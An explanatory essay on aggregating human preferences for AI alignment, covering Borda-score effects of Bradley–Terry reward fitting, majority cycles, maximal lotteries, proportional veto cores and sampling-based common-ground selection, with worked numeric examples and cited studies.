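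The model treats people as noisy judges of one shared scale. If they actually disagree, fitting the model still combines their opinions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another answer drawn at random from those used for comparison. The conditions are that the developer knows what share of the population prefers each answer to each other one, and can give every answer any reward, whatever rewards the others have.

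At the best fit, a small change in r(y) no longer helps, so the win rate that the model predicts for y, averaged over the other answers, equals y's actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with r(y) and depends on nothing else about y, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

An answer can have the highest Borda score even though a majority prefers another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Three of the five rank blue first, so blue is the core. But red wins seven individual comparisons (five against green and two against blue), while blue wins six and green two, so red gets the highest reward. Without green, which all five people rank below red,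 blue would beat red by three votes to two.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with narrower but stronger support. The usual criticism is that this favours bland answers. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Under the same idealised conditions, the fitted reward then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). Blue would come first, but in a majority cycle of three answers, each wins one contest, so all three tie.

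Real reward models can't give each answer its own independent reward, so they can go against even unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that when rewards are linear in fixed features, Bradley–Terry and many similar fitting methods can give the higher of two rewards to one answer even though everybody prefers the other. Suppose the only feature is length, and people usually prefer the longer of two answers but all prefer a particular 200-word answer to a 210-word one. The fitted coefficient is positive, so the 210-word answer gets the higher reward.

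### Majority cycles in preference data

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of answers exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules out such a function because rewards cannot increase all the way around it. If there are finitely many answers, no ties and no cycle, then some answer is unbeaten, as in the proof of Nakamura's theorem. We give it the highest reward, remove it and repeat with lower rewards for the remaining answers. The majorities in the colour example contain no cycle, so some reward function agrees with all of them, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not find one.

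Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is, assuming that each person's ranking is drawn at random from a Luce model. In their introduction, each answer has a positive weight, and a person builds a ranking by choosing one answer after another with probabilities proportional to the weights. Another passage attaches the weights to whole rankings, but both versions make every ranking equally likely if all the weights are equal. With at least three people, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − e^(−p(n)), where n is the number of answers and p(n) is a polynomial that grows with n.

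With three equally weighted people, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, because 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings produce one. Groups of three that share no answers are independent of one another. We can divide 300 answers into 100 such groups, and the probability that none of them has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

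A cycle among poor answers does no harm if some other answer beats all the rest, so Liu and colleagues' result about such winners matters more. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that one answer beats all the others shrinks roughly like 1/√n for three people and like 1/n for any even number of people.

Unlike a spatial model, the Luce model gives answers no positions, and each person draws a ranking independently of everybody else. When all the weights are equal, two answers that differ by a comma can end up at opposite ends of the same person's ranking. In a spatial model, a person's ideal point determines the whole ranking, and similar answers get similar ranks. If three people with Euclidean preferences choose among 101 possible shares of helpfulness, from 0% to 100%, they never produce a majority cycle, because their ideal points lie on a line. Adding more options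 between the existing ones would not change this. Under the Luce model with equal weights, three people ranking the same 101 options would have a cycle at least 84% of the time.

The result therefore matters little for a vote on a few weights. It is more relevant to open-ended answers, which can differ in many ways, but a language model's answers to one prompt are often rewordings of one another. If people's preferences between the rewordings are nearly random, a cycle among them is likely but does little harm.

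### Randomising over answers

When majority preferences contain a cycle, a system can give different answers at different times. The margin of answer y over answer z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A mixture of answers is a maximal lottery if, when we draw one answer from it and one from any other mixture, the expected margin of the first over the second is never negative. We only need to check this against single answers, because the expected margin against a mixture is an average of the expected margins against the answers in it.

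Such a mixture always exists for a finite list of answers. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer and the player whose answer loses pays the other the margin. The game is the same for both players, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a mixed strategy that does not lose on average. If one answer beats all the others, the maximal lottery always selects it.

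In the earlier example of five voters and medical questions, general answers beat refusal by one vote, full answers beat general ones by one vote, and refusal beats full answers by three. The maximal lottery chooses general answers 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Its choice beats refusal by one vote 60% of the time and loses to it by three votes 20% of the time, so its average margin against refusal is zero. Refusal has the highest Borda score if each answer appears equally often in the comparisons, but the lottery chooses it only 20% of the time.

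Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such a mixture. A neural network estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and the language model learns by playing the game against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues state that for one prompt with finitely many answers, and no penalty for departing from a reference model, the solution of this game is the maximal lottery.

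They also compare methods by the worst-case ratio of the best policy's average reward to the method's own. Suppose each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison and η is large, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this limit. For the answer with the highest Borda score, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, and the known upper bound grows like η².

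The mixture, which Liu and colleagues present as a way of preserving minority preferences, does so only when there is a cycle. If 51 of 100 people prefer the same answer to every other, the system always gives that answer, which doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 49. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the method to behave this way, since they count respect for majorities among its advantages.

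A maximal lottery can still lose a vote. In the example with three equal groups, each group cares only about how often the system gives its own answer. In a contest between two single answers, one group votes for each and the third is indifferent, so every margin is zero. The equal mixture is a maximal lottery and no single answer defeats it on average. But if the groups vote on the mixtures themselves, groups 1 and 2 replace it with one that gives their answers half of the time each. (Every other mixture is a maximal lottery here too, so the rule does not choose between them.)

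The same can happen when the maximal lottery is unique. In another example by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green, Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. The majorities form a cycle with equal margins, so the equal mixture is the only maximal lottery. Suppose each person values their favourite colour at 1, their second at 1/2 and their last at 0. The equal mixture is then worth 1/2 to everybody. A mixture with 1/2 red, 1/3 green and 1/6 blue is worth 7/12 to both Ana and Bob, so they vote for it over the equal mixture, although it is worth only 1/3 to Carla. The core can therefore remain empty even when the group can choose lotteries.

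### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Majority rule lets 51 people out of 100 overrule the other 49 on everything. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed a different kind of core, in which a group's power to block options grows with its share of the voters. Roughly, 40% of the voters can rule out the 40% of options they like least.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates this core with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. Under majority rule, the core is a. The proportional veto core lets 40% of the voters block an option if they all prefer more than 60% of the options to it. The forty all prefer b and c, two thirds of the options, to a, so they block a. Everybody prefers b to c, so c is blocked too, leaving only b, which is everybody's first or second choice. Ianovski and Kondratev say this makes sense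 if the options are meeting times, because most people could presumably attend b, while a would leave the hall half-empty. In an election, they see more reason to respect the sixty's preference for a.

With infinitely many options, we have to measure sets of options instead of counting them. *Policy Aggregation* uses volume in the polytope of occupancies. In general, each set of options has a measure, and all the options together have measure 1. A group with a share s of the voters blocks an option x if there is a set of options with measure greater than

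1 − s + ε

such that everybody in the group prefers every option in the set to x. The number ε is a small tolerance, and the ε-proportional veto core is the set of options that no group blocks. If ε is zero, this is the proportional veto core itself.

### Why some option always survives

To prove that the ε-veto core is never empty when ε is above zero, we let the n voters veto options in turn, in any order. Each voter removes the remaining options that they like least, up to a total measure of (1 − ε)/n. After everyone has had a turn, options with a total measure of ε are left. (If a single option has positive measure, several voters can use it up in parts.)

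None of the remaining options is blocked. Suppose that x remains but a group of t voters blocks it, using a set S of options that they all prefer to x. Because x was still available when each member of the group had a turn, and survived, the member removed only options that they liked no better than x. So no member removed anything in S. Together the members removed options with measure t(1 − ε)/n, all of them outside S, and S has a measure greater than 1 − t/n + ε. The two add up to more than

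1 + ε(1 − t/n)

which is at least 1. But all the options together have measure 1, so this is a contradiction.

Without the tolerance ε, the core can be empty. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give an example where options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on have measures 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and every voter prefers higher numbers. All the voters together can block an option if they all prefer some set of positive measure to it. The next option is always such a set, so every option is blocked. With a positive ε, options with high enough numbers survive.

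If the space is compact and preferences are continuous, the exact core cannot be empty when the ε-veto core is nonempty for every ε > 0. We can take a point from the ε-veto core for smaller and smaller values of ε, and some sequence of these points approaches a limit. If a group blocked the limit by some margin, it would also block points close enough to it, so the limit is in the exact core. The space of weights that sum to one is compact, so this result applies to them if the voters' preferences over them are continuous.

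### The three groups again

In the three-answer example, we can measure a set of mixtures by its share of the triangle's area. The equal mixture gives each answer a third of the time, and each group prefers the mixtures that give its answer more often than that. These form a triangle with two thirds of the original height and width, so they cover 4/9 of the area. A single group has a third of the voters and needs more than 2/3 of the area to block. The mixtures that two groups both prefer give each of their answers more than a third of the time. These cover 1/9 of the area, and two groups need more than 1/3 to block. No mixture is better than the equal mixture for all three groups. The equal mixture therefore can't be blocked by any group or combination of groups.

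A policy that always gives answer 1 is not in the veto core. Group 2 can block it alone because it prefers every mixture that ever gives answer 2, which is the whole triangle apart from one edge. Group 3 can block the mixture that gives answers 1 and 2 half of the time each, which defeated the equal mixture under majority rule. The veto core consists of the mixtures in which each answer has a share of at least 18.4% and at most 57.7%, about 19% of the triangle. This is between the results under majority rule, where no mixture was stable, and unanimity, where all of them were, because a group's power to block a mixture depends on how many alternatives it prefers, whereas a majority can defeat a mixture if it prefers a single alternative.

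A proportional veto can also let a minority secure harmful answers. Suppose 90 people want the system always to give answer 1, ten want it always to give answer 2, and both sides have linear preferences over mixtures. If the system gives answer 1 less than 90% of the time, the ninety can block it, and if it does so more than 90% of the time, the ten can. The only stable policy therefore gives answer 2 10% of the time. That may be fair for a question of taste, but it is a poor result if answer 2 is instructions for making a weapon. Somebody would have to remove such options before the vote.

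The veto core may also contain many options. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that with completely random rankings, many voters and a fixed list of options, it contains half of the options on average. *Policy Aggregation* therefore picks the policy with the highest total reward among those that survive the vetoes. No other policy is then better for one person without being worse for another, but the choice depends on comparing different people's rewards.

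The same work proposes a rule that avoids such comparisons. A policy's score for each person is the share of all policies that the person likes no better, and the rule chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. In the three-answer example, this is the equal mixture, which each group prefers to 5/9 of the others. The average of all policies always scores at least 1/e, about 36.8%, for everybody. This follows from the inequality behind the 64% rule, because each person's preferences cut the polytope in two. In a simulation of warehouse inspections, where five people each cared about a different warehouse, the rule gave them almost equal returns, while maximising the total reward nearly ignored one person.

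### Finding common ground by sampling

Nobody can rank infinitely many options, so Chooi and colleagues sample some of them. They have in mind systems like the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. It turns group members' opinions into candidate statements and selects one by the Schulze rule, which follows pairwise majorities. Chooi and colleagues want a statement in the veto core, so that a minority can rule out what it finds worst.

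In their method, a language model or another source produces a set of statements. The organisers repeatedly pick a random voter, who strikes out the statement they like least, until one statement remains. This applies the argument from the existence proof to a sample. The number of statements needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of voters. No method can do much better in the worst case, because it may have to tell whether the source produces a statement slightly more or slightly less than half the time.

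The guarantee requires a large sample. For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. If voters compared two statements at a time, eliminating all but one would take about 58 million comparisons. Only a model that predicts people's preferences could make that many comparisons, and its errors would also affect the result.

In their experiments, much smaller samples worked. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each on a political topic, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each method used only 20 statements and 20 of the voters. The researchers calculated the smallest ε for which the chosen statement was in the ε-veto core of the full group, so a lower ε is better. The veto method was veto by consumption, in which all the voters use up their least favourite options at once and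 at the same speed. Ianovski and Kondratev designed it so that the order of voters would not matter.

| Method | Abortion, all voters | Healthcare, all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda score | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Choosing the statement with the most first places did worse than choosing at random, since the statement that the most people rank first can still be near the bottom of many other people's rankings. A language model asked to write a common-ground statement itself, knowing only the topic, did about as well as the Schulze rule on abortion (0.0103). It did far worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives, scoring 0.28 on abortion, against 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for the veto method. Giving the model descriptions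 of the voters improved its score to 0.11.

The voters in these results were simulated, and one model both wrote and ranked the statements. Real voters' rankings may be noisier, and a sample of 20 might then represent the group less well. The comparison with conservative voters still shows how far what a model generates as common ground can be from what a particular group would accept.

### Options that nobody accepts

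A veto core depends only on rankings, so it can contain only options that everybody finds unacceptable. Suppose ten people judge eleven options. Each person ranks a different one of the first ten last, and all of them rank the eleventh second to last. Everybody accepts all the options except their bottom two. Each person alone can block their last choice, because they prefer 10/11 of the options to it and one person needs to prefer only more than 9/10. The eleventh option is therefore the only one in the veto core, although nobody accepts it and nine people accept each of the others.

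In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) deal with such cases by asking people which options they accept as well as how they rank them. They want to decide which options a society should permit, so the answer can be several options or none. Only people who find an option unacceptable may help block it. In their preferred version, a group's blocking power is its size divided by the number of people who accept the option, rather than by the total number of voters. If a group contains s of the n voters and everyone else accepts the options in question, the group can rule out a share s/(n − s) of them. Ten people in a hundred can then block 11% of the options, and 40 can block 67%. No option can pass if most people find it unacceptable.

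This version no longer guarantees an answer. Moulin showed that some option is certain to survive only if no group's blocking power exceeds its share of the voters, and here groups have more. In the example with eleven options, each person still blocks their last choice and nobody accepts the eleventh, so nothing passes. Having no answer is reasonable for a list of permitted behaviours, since a system can refuse, but not for weights on reward functions, which must have some value.

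Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, accepting every answer with majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked by proportional veto. In 52, the version with ordinary proportional power let through an answer that most people did not accept. Their preferred version did neither in any dataset, as their theorems guarantee.

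Another dataset comes close to a vote on objective vectors. It covers 137 people from the Moral Machine, each represented by 24 inferred weights. In each of 60 cases, the researchers applied their own rules to these weights to generate each person's approvals of 100 policies, each described by a list of numbers. In every case, at least one policy was acceptable to all 137 people. Because the approvals were generated this way, the result is weak evidence that real people would agree.

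### How to measure the options

The main objection to the veto core is that the result depends on how one measures or samples the options. The same is true of Borda scores, which depend on which answers are compared. In the medical example, either method can put any of the three answers first. The table varies the shares of refusals, general answers and full answers in the sample while keeping the voters' rankings the same.

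| Refusals | General answers | Full answers | Highest Borda score | Veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | Refusal | Refusal |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | General | Refusal |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | Full | General |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | Refusal | Full |

A common answer raises the Borda score of whatever beats it. In the veto core, a common answer is hard to block because the other answers have too little measure. Whoever controls the source of the answers can therefore influence either result. This could matter in practice, since the survey by Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled from a language model often included none that expressed traditional values. People who hold such values could rarely block anything, because they would see too few answers they prefer.

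The maximal lottery is the same in every row because exact copies of an answer don't change its total share, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery. For Bradley–Terry rewards, they describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, which requires the developer to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

Volume has the same weakness, because it depends on how we describe the options. In the earlier example with one weight on caution, 40% of the range of weights gave full answers, 20% gave general answers and 40% gave refusals. If we count the answers themselves, each is a third of the options.

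Chooi and colleagues reply that every voting rule weights the options somehow. A rule that treats all options alike implicitly gives them equal weight, which can be a bad choice. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 people like only 0 while one likes only 1. An even spread over the interval gives no weight to the only two options that anybody wants. Chooi and colleagues see the distribution as a measure of how much influence each group deserves, so the voters must find it broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, meaning one without the later training that shapes a chatbot's opinions, or a model trained for the purpose. They also suggest drawing a random voter and producing a statement that represents that person's view.

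This shows that somebody must choose a distribution, but not which distribution is fair. Drawing voters at random seems the most defensible, because a view's weight then depends on how many people hold it. If each person states their favourite option, an option's weight equals its share of first places. In the medical example, refusals and general answers get 40% each and full answers get 20%. Refusals and general answers are both in the veto core.

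*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) compares ways of weighting options in a model where voters and options are points in a space and people prefer nearer options. It evaluates each weighting by the worst-case ratio between the voters' total distance to the chosen option and their total distance to the best one. With first-place weights this ratio is at most 3, and no rule that chooses one option from rankings alone, without randomising, can guarantee less. With equal weights it can reach 2m − 1 for m options, or 199 for 100 options. Equal weights protect minorities but may lead to a much larger total distance.

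With first-place weights, an option that nobody ranks first has no weight, so it doesn't help voters block another option even if they all prefer it. Rossi adds a small weight to every option, which rules out any option that everybody likes less than some other option. The worst-case ratio of 3 still holds if the added weight is small enough for the number of voters.

In Chooi and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote the statements in imitation of the voters, so the model's tendencies could still have influenced the distribution. The organisers of a public vote could instead ask participants to write their own statements, and pick a participant at random for each draw. Every participant would then have the same weight, however many statements they submitted.
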